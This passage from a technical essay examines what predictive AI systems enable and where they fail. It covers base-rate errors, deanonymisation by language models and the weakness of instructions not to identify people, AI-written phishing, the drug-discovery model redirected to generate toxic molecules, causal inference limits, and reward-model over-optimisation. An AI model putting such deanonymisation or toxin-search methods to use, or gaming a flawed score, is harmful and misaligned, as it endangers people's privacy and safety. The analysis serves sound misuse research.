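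Institutions sometimes get this wrong by using a score in a place where the event is rarer than in the training data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to decide whom to hold before trial. Its developers built it from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so courts that followed its thresholds jailed too many people.

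How much false alarms deter a malicious user depends on how much that user loses by acting on them. A fraudster who emails all 10,089 flagged people loses almost nothing on the 9,999 mistakes. A stalker who has to visit each address loses time and risks arrest. A police force that doesn't care about innocent people may arrest everyone on the list, and nearly all the harm then falls on people who were wrongly flagged.

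Unmasking accounts runs into the same problem, because many of the accounts an attacker tries will have no match in the attacker's data. Lermen and colleagues calculate the share of an attack's answers that are correct as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is the share of those that the attack matches correctly, and W is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match for which it gives a name anyway. They estimate that even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of the matches while keeping precision at 90%.

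That estimate is fragile because it depends on the researchers having seen no false matches at that threshold among about 5,000 accounts that had no true match. With π at 0.0001 and T at 0.09, precision of 90% requires F to be at most about one in a million. If F were really 6 in 10,000, a test of that size would still show no false matches about 5% of the time, and precision would be about 1.5%. The researchers call their broader conclusion a conjecture.

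### People who change their behaviour

Identifying someone is easier than predicting what they will do. Wang and colleagues cite a study of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) found that police officers in England and Wales also predicted serious repeat abuse poorly. Their predictions were in some cases worse than chance, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that a prediction had changed the outcome.

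People also adapt when they learn that they are being predicted, as Lucas's households adapt to a new policy. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences based on predicted accident risk. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, although moving doesn't make them better drivers. Similarly, a smuggler who knows that the Border Patrol looks for unusual routes can choose an ordinary one.

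Wen and Li tested how well disguising interviews prevents models from identifying the subjects. They used 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. On average, the models identified 75% of the subjects from the original text. Masking names and places with standard software reduced this average to 62%, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85% of the interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones reduced the average to 34%, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Giving false details therefore helps people who start early enough, but they cannot change old posts that someone else has already copied.

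### Harms that take many steps

A single fact contributes much less to a long project, such as building a weapon. Suppose a project has ten steps, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and any failure ends it. The attacker succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A forecast that makes one step certain raises this only to about once in 500. But a predictor that helped at every step, raising each chance from 50% to 90%, would raise the chance of success to 35%. To help that much, it would have to answer new questions as the project went on, many of them about what would happen if the attacker tried something different. (A later section covers harmful designs that people find by searching over a predictive model.)

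Some harmful projects are short enough for existing systems to do most of the work. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Heiding and colleagues in which agents gathered public information about people and used it to write phishing emails. The agents compiled comprehensive profiles for 88% of their targets, and recipients clicked on the emails about as often as they clicked on emails written by human experts.

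### Misuse and autonomous action

Proposals for AI that only predicts, such as Scientist AI, mostly address the danger of a system that pursues its own goals. Removing those goals doesn't change what the system's users want. A stalker, for example, may even prefer a predictor that reliably answers questions and does nothing else.

Preventing misuse requires limits on who can use a predictor, which questions it answers and what data it can access. Wen and Li tested a simple limit by instructing models not to identify anyone. On the same 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%. Two combinations of model and settings never gave the right name, but another still did for 58% of the interviews. When models withheld a name, 58% of their answers still described the person in substantial detail, including their employer or field of research. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave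 the instruction out.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking such requests, because their method breaks the work into summarising, searching and ranking, which each look like ordinary tasks. They see more promise in limiting how much user data outsiders can collect from online platforms, which would make even a very good predictor less useful to a stalker.

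## What passive data can and cannot teach about the effects of actions

To help with a long project, a predictor has to estimate what would happen if somebody tried something new. It can draw only on its training data, which are passive because the predictor reads or watches what happened and never intervenes. A theorem limits what anyone can learn about the effects of actions from passive data. It limits systems trained on text less than it seems to, because people have already run many experiments and written down the results.

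### Two lamps in a window

Suppose two lamps stand in a window across the street. On half of all evenings both are on, and on the other half both are off. The right lamp may have a light sensor that turns it on when the left lamp is on and off when it is not. Or a hidden timer may turn both lamps on or both off at random each evening, with equal probability. Let X be the state of the left lamp and Y the state of the right, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

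| | Sensor | Hidden timer |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | 50% of evenings | 50% of evenings |
| Both lamps off | 50% of evenings | 50% of evenings |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 100% | 100% |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 100% | 50% |

Someone who watches the window for years can predict the right lamp perfectly from the left one without knowing how the lamps are wired. Switching on the left lamp by hand will probably reveal the wiring within a few evenings, because if a timer controls both lamps, the right one will stay dark half the time.

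*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of doubt can arise about every system. The paper describes a system by a *structural causal model*, which has hidden random variables and an equation for each visible variable that sets its value from the other variables. Such a model determines the answers to questions at three layers: which things go together, what follows from an action, and what would have happened in a particular past case if somebody had acted differently. For a given system, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the system at the lower layer also matches it at the higher one.

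The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost all models, no layer collapses. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The exceptions only concern the top layer. In the sensor example, Y copies X without noise, so experiments also determine what would have happened on past evenings. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system, some other model has the same observational distribution but different effects of actions.

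The proof constructs this other model. If the variables depend on one another at all, a single hidden variable can set all of them and reproduce the data, as the timer does. If they are independent, the other model can contain an effect that never appears in the data. In the paper's example, 50% of patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups, so the treatment looks useless. But a quarter of patients would recover only if treated, and none of them get the treatment. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

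The theorem shows that passive data alone cannot answer some causal questions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not make causal inference from such data impossible. Much research in their field identifies which extra assumptions are enough to answer a given question.

### How much information is missing

Passive data about the two lamps leave one yes-or-no question open, but data about larger systems can leave many more. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the effects of setting each variable, given the full observational distribution as input.

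Ten lamps will always go on and off together if one follows a coin flip and each of the others copies another lamp, with no loops. There are 10⁹ ways to wire them like this, and all of them look the same to an observer, so watching the lamps provides none of the roughly 30 bits needed to specify the right one.

Emadi also gives a construction in which the gap grows with the square of the number of variables. In a version with 21 lamps, a coin flip sets the first lamp, and ten lamps in a middle row copy it. Each of the ten lamps in a back row is linked to some set of middle lamps, and it comes on only when the first lamp and all the middle lamps in that set are on. All the lamps still go on and off together, so one sentence describes the observational distribution, but specifying which of the 10 × 10 possible links are present takes 100 bits. If the links were chosen at random, someone who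 only watched would have at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting the effects of every action right, however long they watched. Someone who could switch off the middle lamps one at a time could find all the links in ten experiments, because the back lamps linked to the lamp that was switched off would always be off, while the others would still come on half the time. With 1,000 lamps in each row, the gap would be a million bits.

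Emadi shows that the gap shrinks to a constant that does not grow with the size of the system if three conditions hold: the forecaster knows the causal graph, meaning which variables directly affect which; every combination of values sometimes occurs (*positivity*); and there are no hidden common causes. The clinic with 1,000 patients met all three once the forecaster learned the severity, but the clinic that gave every older patient the same treatment violated positivity. Unrecorded frailty would be a hidden common cause, and Emadi constructs systems in which such causes leave a gap of half a bit per variable, even for somebody who knows the graph.

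Other assumptions can replace knowledge of the graph. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) recall that passive data determine the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. But they also prove a version of the hierarchy theorem and conclude from it that assumptions strong enough to license causal inferences cannot be verified statistically. The assumptions therefore have to come from somewhere other than the data.

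Emadi's lamps are a worst case, designed to hide as much as possible, but ordinary neural networks can have the same problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. More pictures of the same kind would not help, because they would never contain the combinations needed to tell shape and hue apart.

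### Experiments in the training data

People write about what affects what, so internet text describes large parts of the causal graph. They also write about what happened when they intervened. A system trained on this text therefore has much more to learn from than a record of observed events.

In a randomised trial, a coin toss or its equivalent replaces whatever normally decides who gets a treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this is how experimenters carry out the do-operation in practice. So for the kind of people in the trial,

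P(Y | X = x, and a coin set X) = P(Y | do(X = x))

The left side is an ordinary conditional probability, which a system can learn by predicting the results sections of trial reports. Suppose a predictor has read many accounts of the clinic's patients, some of whom took part in a trial and none of which mention severity. If it is calibrated, its forecast depends on how the text describes the choice of treatment:

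| What the text says about a patient | Forecast of recovery |
|---|---|
| The doctor chose the treatment | 50% |
| The doctor chose no treatment | 68% |
| A coin assigned the treatment | 65% |
| A coin assigned no treatment | 50% |

This does not contradict the theorem. The text includes how each patient came to be treated, which the clinic's records lacked, and it covers cases in which a coin flip decided the treatment. We still need the causal assumption that the reports are true and the coin really did decide.

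The wording of the question also matters. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes a problem with using GPT-4 to simulate how demand for a product changes with its price. If the prompt gives a price and leaves other details open, the model may fill them in differently at different prices. For example, a low price might suggest that rival shops are also holding sales, and the simulated demand would then reflect both the low price and the rival sales. The prompt has to specify that the price changed and everything else stayed the same.

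Trial reports also have limits. Nobody has run trials of most possible actions, and if journals prefer striking results, a predictor trained on them will overestimate effects. Trials on a few hundred households also don't show what happens when a government changes its policy for everyone, because people's expectations then change, as Lucas described. Predicting the effects of an action that nobody has tried requires extrapolating from similar actions or testing it.

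### Learning to experiment from a textbook

People also record how they find things out, which is itself a skill. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to experiment by reading about other people's experiments, and then discover causal links absent from its training data.

Their argument that this is possible in principle divides the task into two phases. Suppose the training data show an expert dealing with many different systems. In each, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach some goal. The experimenting phase is easy to imitate because the sequence of actions is always the same. After carrying out that sequence on a new system, the learner has all the information needed to work out the causal links. The learner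 then has to choose the best action by generalising from how the expert used such results. The hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the learner now has interventional data.

To test this, the researchers used systems of five variables, A to E, and drew new links, link strengths and noise levels for each episode. An expert first set each variable once, over five steps. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and took the best action given what it had found. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions without ever acting during training, much as language models learn from text.

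The researchers built the training data so that D never affected E, directly or through other variables, although common causes could make the two correlate. At test time, the network faced systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and it had to run its own experiments and then maximise E. It could not simply transfer what it had learned about other pairs of variables, because each variable had its own inputs and actions. It still earned close to the highest possible reward.

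Simpler rules can also earn some reward in this task, so the researchers compared the network's choices with four of them:

- repeat whichever experiment gave the target its highest value
- repeat whichever experiment changed the target most, reversing it if the change was downward
- choose the variable most correlated with the target
- do the same after controlling for the other variables

The network's choices matched the optimal plan significantly more closely than they matched any of these rules. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen marked together.

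The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next word, without further training. In the game it was given, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties secretly determines which object earns a reward. The player can change an object so that it stands out in one property, pick it up and see whether the reward comes. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the secret property was always one of the same two. The model then had to play a game in which the third property determined the reward. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably when they included both.

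Explanations also helped the smaller networks with confounding. In one experiment, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards gave no evidence of which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one property, such as shape, later chose objects by that property. Written explanations can therefore provide the kind of outside knowledge that Emadi's result requires, and ordinary text contains many of them.

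These were small worlds with few possible experiments. Chinchilla picked from a list of options, and the researchers had chosen the worked examples that gave the best results on the two familiar properties. Imitation can also go wrong in other ways, such as when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which a later section covers.

The result also requires that the AI system be able to intervene at test time. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in a follow-up that observing a new system was not enough. A predictor that only answers questions cannot intervene by itself. But it may have learned which experiment to run next, and a user can provide the intervention by running that experiment and typing in the result.

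### Do language models only recite causal facts?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical in *Causal Parrots*. A person can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperatures on many mountains and inferring the relationship, or by reading about it on Wikipedia. They argue that language models learn in the second way. A model learns which statements of causal facts tend to go with which questions, and repeats them when asked. In their view this exploits a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions that the theorem requires are themselves part of the data. This reliance on text also explains why the models are unreliable, since text contains false causal claims as well as true ones.

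Lampinen and colleagues quote the conclusion of an earlier version of this argument: "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". The five-variable experiment counts against that conclusion, because no training episode contained the link from D to E, so the network could not have recited it. But that network learned from millions of clean demonstrations by a perfect expert, so its success does not show that a given language model reasons about causes when it answers a given question. The same model may recite some causal facts, such as that altitude lowers temperature, and also be able to investigate a machine it has never encountered.

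Whether a predictor recites an answer or works it out often doesn't matter for judging what it makes possible. Zečević and colleagues themselves count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. A recited answer is just as useful to someone who wants to know what a well-studied poison does. The difference matters for actions whose effects nobody has written down.

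### Tests of current models

CLadder (Jin et al., 2023), the best-known benchmark for causal reasoning, does a poor job of distinguishing reasoning from recitation. A program generates its yes-or-no questions from formal causal models, and each question supplies the causal graph and the probabilities needed to answer it. According to figures reproduced in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 with a prompt designed for causal reasoning correctly answered 83.4% of questions about associations but only 67.5% of those about interventions. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% overall.

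*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions state how often an outcome occurs with and without some factor, then ask whether introducing the factor would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, so a model that confused P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)) would do well. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the questions scored 87%. When the researchers deleted the causal graph and the background conditions, five leading models lost 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

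Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from a different group, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. But the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which does not fit this explanation neatly. Some surface patterns do carry over, and the language models apparently failed to use them. CounterBench's questions are about what would have happened in past cases, the top layer of the hierarchy, so failing at them does not show that a model cannot predict the effects of actions.

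Neither benchmark tests what a person with a practical problem needs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies all the necessary information, so it cannot test whether a model can detect when the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion. CLadder also doesn't require the model to gather evidence.

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested that directly. In their repair task, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and a language-model agent has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. In each, it can either measure 400 units as they currently run or set any of about 25 controls and measure the effect on 400 new units. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so reciting facts about greenhouses does not help. The systems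 also contain traps. In some, a control's correlation with the output has the opposite sign from its effect, and in others a control improves the reported output without improving the real one.

An answer counted as acceptable if the fix achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent explained the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra did this in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. These numbers are rough, since three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol on the same systems gave 43%, 22% and 31%.

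The models did much better when they didn't have to decide what to investigate. In a separate set of questions, the researchers specified which effect to measure and let the models gather data on it. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best, although it almost never repaired a system. Strong models can therefore usually answer a precise causal question if they can run experiments, but they are worse at choosing the question.

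Some models also did worse because they had trouble keeping track of results. In the standard setup, an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%.

GPT-6 Astra found a working fix, with or without a correct explanation, in 53% of systems. A short script did almost as well, at 51%. It measured the system once, ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output, and then tested them within the same limit of 15 experiments. A pure predictor can provide this kind of ranking, but Chen and colleagues note that a fix chosen from correlations alone usually fails in these systems. Correlations were still a good guide to which controls to test, and a few experiments ruled out many of the misleading ones. The script could not handle systems with two independent causes,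 or those in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another. No language model repaired more than 6% of either kind.

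## Planning by searching over a predictive model

The short script that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at repairing simulated greenhouses had to try its guesses on the system itself. A planner with a world model can try them inside the model, where a mistake costs only computing time. The method is a short loop:

1. List candidate plans, each of them a sequence of actions.
2. Use the model to predict where each plan leads.
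3. Score each predicted outcome by how close it comes to the goal.
4. Keep the best plans, generate variations on them, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, carry out the best plan, or only its first few actions before planning again.

The predictor does step 2. The rest is ordinary code, and the scoring rule that expresses the goal may take up a single line.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, describe a typical version of this method using DINO-WM, a model that predicts how camera images will change as a simulated agent moves. In the Wall task, the agent must get through a door into another room. The planner draws 300 random sequences of 25 small movements and predicts where each would end. It keeps the 30 whose predicted endings best match a picture of the goal, then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds,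 it has examined 9,000 plans without moving the agent. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that developers train models like this one only to predict the next state. The user supplies the goal later, when asking for a plan.

### From filter to target

A small change can turn a predictor used to avoid harm into part of a search for it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that generated candidate molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. While preparing a talk on misuse for an arms-control conference, its researchers changed the penalty into a reward. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve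 agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the study demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such software but did not establish how toxic the new molecules are. That is a fair reading, but someone who wants a weapon needs only a few of the 40,000 predictions to be right.

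The predictor provided the knowledge, existing code did the searching, and changing a sign set the goal. Somebody would still have had to make the molecules. Urbina and colleagues warned that many companies synthesise chemicals to order with few checks. They also suggested that developers offer such models through an online interface to control how people use them.

### Planners built on learned models

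MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess and Atari video games without being given the rules. It chose each move by searching through a tree of predicted continuations. It learned from its own games and predicted only what the search needed, such as rewards and the likely final result, so it was never a pure predictor. The Dreamer systems, which began at about the same time, train a policy on experience that a world model generates. The trained policy can then act without searching before every move. Zhu presents planning at the moment of action and simulated practice beforehand as two uses of the same knowledge in a world model.

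Several recent systems separate prediction from planning more fully. V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWM and JEPA-WM first learn to predict, and a separate planner then searches over their predictions, much as in DINO-WM.

### How prediction errors add up

A model's small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a long plan. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gives an upper bound on the model's error in estimating the value of a policy.

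Let each step bring a reward between 0 and 1, and let a discount factor γ of 0.99 make each reward count 1% less than one a step earlier. A policy that earns 1 at every step then has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so all values lie between 0 and 100. Let ε be the model's largest error about the next state, for any state and any action. The measure of error is *total variation distance*, the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any set of next states. If the model has the rewards right, its estimate of a policy's value is off by at most

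γε / (1 − γ)²

With ε at 0.001, this is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 points out of 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is slightly too pessimistic. It counts a fresh error at every step, even in cases where the prediction has already gone wrong. (Their version of the formula has an extra 2 in the denominator, because they measure error on a scale that gives numbers twice as large.) In the notation used here, their improved limit is

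1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which comes to 9.0. No lower limit is possible, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose a machine really pays 1 at every step for ever, but the model gives it a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down for good. The true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 91.

The old limit quickly becomes useless. With an error of 1% per step, it allows the estimate to be off by 99 points, while the improved limit allows about 50. Longer horizons also require more accurate models. If γ rises to 0.999, so that values run up to 1,000, an error of 0.1% per step can put the estimate off by half that range.

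Because a planner compares policies, it can choose one that is worse than the best by up to twice the error in its value estimates. If it overrates the policy it chooses by 9 points and underrates the best one by 9, the chosen policy could be 18 points worse.

These guarantees require a small error for *every* state and action, and accuracy on past data does not provide that. Imagine that the operators of a factory opened a certain valve fully in 1 of every 10,000 recorded steps. A model that is completely wrong about the open valve and perfect about everything else has an average error of 0.0001, ten times smaller than the 0.001 above. Training for accuracy hardly penalises the mistake. But if the model wrongly predicts that opening the valve doubles output, a planner will open it at every step. (Under the causal hierarchy theorem, passive records may not determine an action's effects even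 when the action is common.)

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The valve is an extreme case of something that happens whenever people choose by estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. In one of the paper's examples, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. With 10,000 such options, the highest estimate would average about 3.9.

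The option with the highest estimate may disappoint, but it is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options. Picking the highest estimate works less well when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 1, while 20 little-studied options are worth 0 and have estimates with a standard deviation of 1. In 97% of cases, at least one of the 20 will look better than the certain option, and a planner that takes the top estimate will pick something worthless.

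Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moving it further when the evidence is weak. A predictor that did this perfectly would score each option at its true average value given all the data. Anyone who chose based on those data would then not be disappointed on average, however hard they searched. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this fact in a proof. A real predictor can be accurate and calibrated on past cases and still fall well short of this standard.

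Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how far the results of decisions can fall short of a model's predictions. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from basing decisions on data. In all but two, the researchers used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. Bastani and colleagues then simulated a programme for assigning refugees to cities in which no way of assigning people could beat a random one. The usual method still produced an estimate that employment would rise by about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes of this kind range from 22% to 75%.

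Bastani and colleagues prove that the method can produce large false gains even when the model is accurate and calibrated, past assignments were random, and researchers use separate halves of the data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Researchers often defend the method by citing one or more of these safeguards. Splitting the data removes errors due to chance, but both halves can lead to the same bias. For example, many methods pull their estimates towards zero where data are sparse. This does little harm on past cases, but it can matter a great deal when a new policy sends people to places where few people like them have gone before.

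When past assignments were random, a better method is to count only the people who happened to be assigned where the new policy would have sent them, and weight them to represent everyone. This replaces the forecast with experimental results. After seeing the critique, one of the groups behind the published estimates used this kind of method and established that its programme does bring gains. The policy was an improvement, even though the forecasts had been poor evidence for it.

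### What happens when the search goes on too long

A planner's scoring rule can also be a learned predictor. Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then search for answers it scores highly. The simplest search, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how searching for answers that a reward model scores highly affects their true quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. Its judgements were treated as the truth and used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As the researchers searched harder for answers that the smaller models scored highly, the predicted score kept rising, but the true score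 rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n and measures how far the search has moved away from the language model's ordinary answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. They obtained a similar curve when they used reinforcement learning in place of best-of-n. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

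The fall in the true score is more serious than the disappointment Smith and Winkler described. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the reward model's errors were simple random noise, the true score would keep rising, but more slowly than predicted. Since it fell, the search must also have found kinds of answers that the reward model systematically overrates.

Better reward models raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched through up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The best true score achieved at any search length grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. Their theory also implies that the number of answers worth searching through grows at most in proportion to the number of training comparisons.

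Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in planning. After every round of search, they carried out the planner's best plan to see whether it worked. On the Wall task, the plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted better and better results. The harm from longer searches varied across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

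Tian and colleagues found that the model's predicted distance from the goal was barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that worked from plans that had stopped working. Forbidding movements larger than any in the training data helped on Wall but not on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary movements into sequences that the model mispredicted.

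Tian and colleagues had much more success with a different repair. They trained a small network to infer which movements would lead from one predicted state to the next, and penalised plans whose actual movements did not match the inferred ones. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. Much of the trouble on Wall came from training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. Correcting those records and retraining the model raised success to 82%.

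Over-optimisation is therefore weak protection against a dangerous planner. It makes very long searches fail, but moderate searches improved results in these experiments, and people running a search can stop it early, check its plans or improve the model.

### An accurate model with the wrong goal

A planner with an accurate model can also do harm because it finds what the scoring rule rewards, and the rule may leave out things people care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable planner with a fixed goal about outcomes will end in catastrophe, meaning results much worse than those of a system that knows nothing about its surroundings. In the paper's setting, the planner has complete knowledge of the world, and the only flaw is that its goal merely approximates what the designer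 wants.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would be harmless, because writing a change that the engineers accept takes skill. A very capable system that maximises a score based on outages and test results could find extreme ways to raise it. To make the goal safe, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people value. They also show that limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

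The proof assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill would nearly always be ruinous. This is a strong assumption, plausible for a system that can rearrange much of the world but much less so for one that schedules deliveries. Where it holds, better predictions make a badly chosen goal more dangerous, because they help a planner carry out a plan nobody wanted just as they help it avoid walking into a wall.

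### From competence back to knowledge

The argument so far has been that a system can use a predictive model to plan. Two theorems show that, conversely, some kinds of competence require a model.

Richens and Everitt study decisions that do not affect the environment, such as whether to take an umbrella. They define an agent's *regret* as how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They consider an agent that has a policy for each of various changes to parts of the environment. For almost all such problems, if the agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, its policies contain an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. When regret is small, the errors in that model are at most proportional to the regret.

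The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose a person carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and a machine makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 10%, the total chance is q + 0.1(1 − q), which reaches 20% when q is about 11%. An observer who sees the person start carrying an umbrella at that point can work out that the natural chance is 10%. The observer can then force a barometer to show a storm and repeat the procedure. If the switch still comes at 11%, the barometer does not affect the rain.

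Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after such changes, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's errors. So for these decisions, robust competence and causal knowledge imply each other. The theorems do not cover agents, such as robots or companies, whose actions change the situation they face next.

Richens and colleagues do cover that case. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, in which it can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n subgoals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several such series. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then reveals the probability P that a given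 action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, and a transition that happens half the time, this simplifies to 1/√(n − 1). An agent this competent at goals of depth 101 must have a model that gives the probability to within 10 percentage points, and one this competent at depth 10,001 must have a model that gives it to within 1 point. An agent with long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails. It can still misjudge how likely rare events are, because the possible error is large compared with their probability P.

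An observer can extract a probability by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to press a button 100 times and show by its first move whether it is aiming for at most 30 flashes of a light or for more than 30. The observer changes the threshold until the agent changes its choice, which shows how often pressing the button makes the light flash. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

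Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its policy reveals nothing definite about any transition probability. Intuitively, the agent only has to know which action is more likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The information may also be less than a full causal model. If two lamps always change together, an agent that knows how its own actions affect the pair can reach its goals without knowing whether one lamp controls the other. Richens and Everitt's agents would need to know this, because they have to cope with changes to the wiring.

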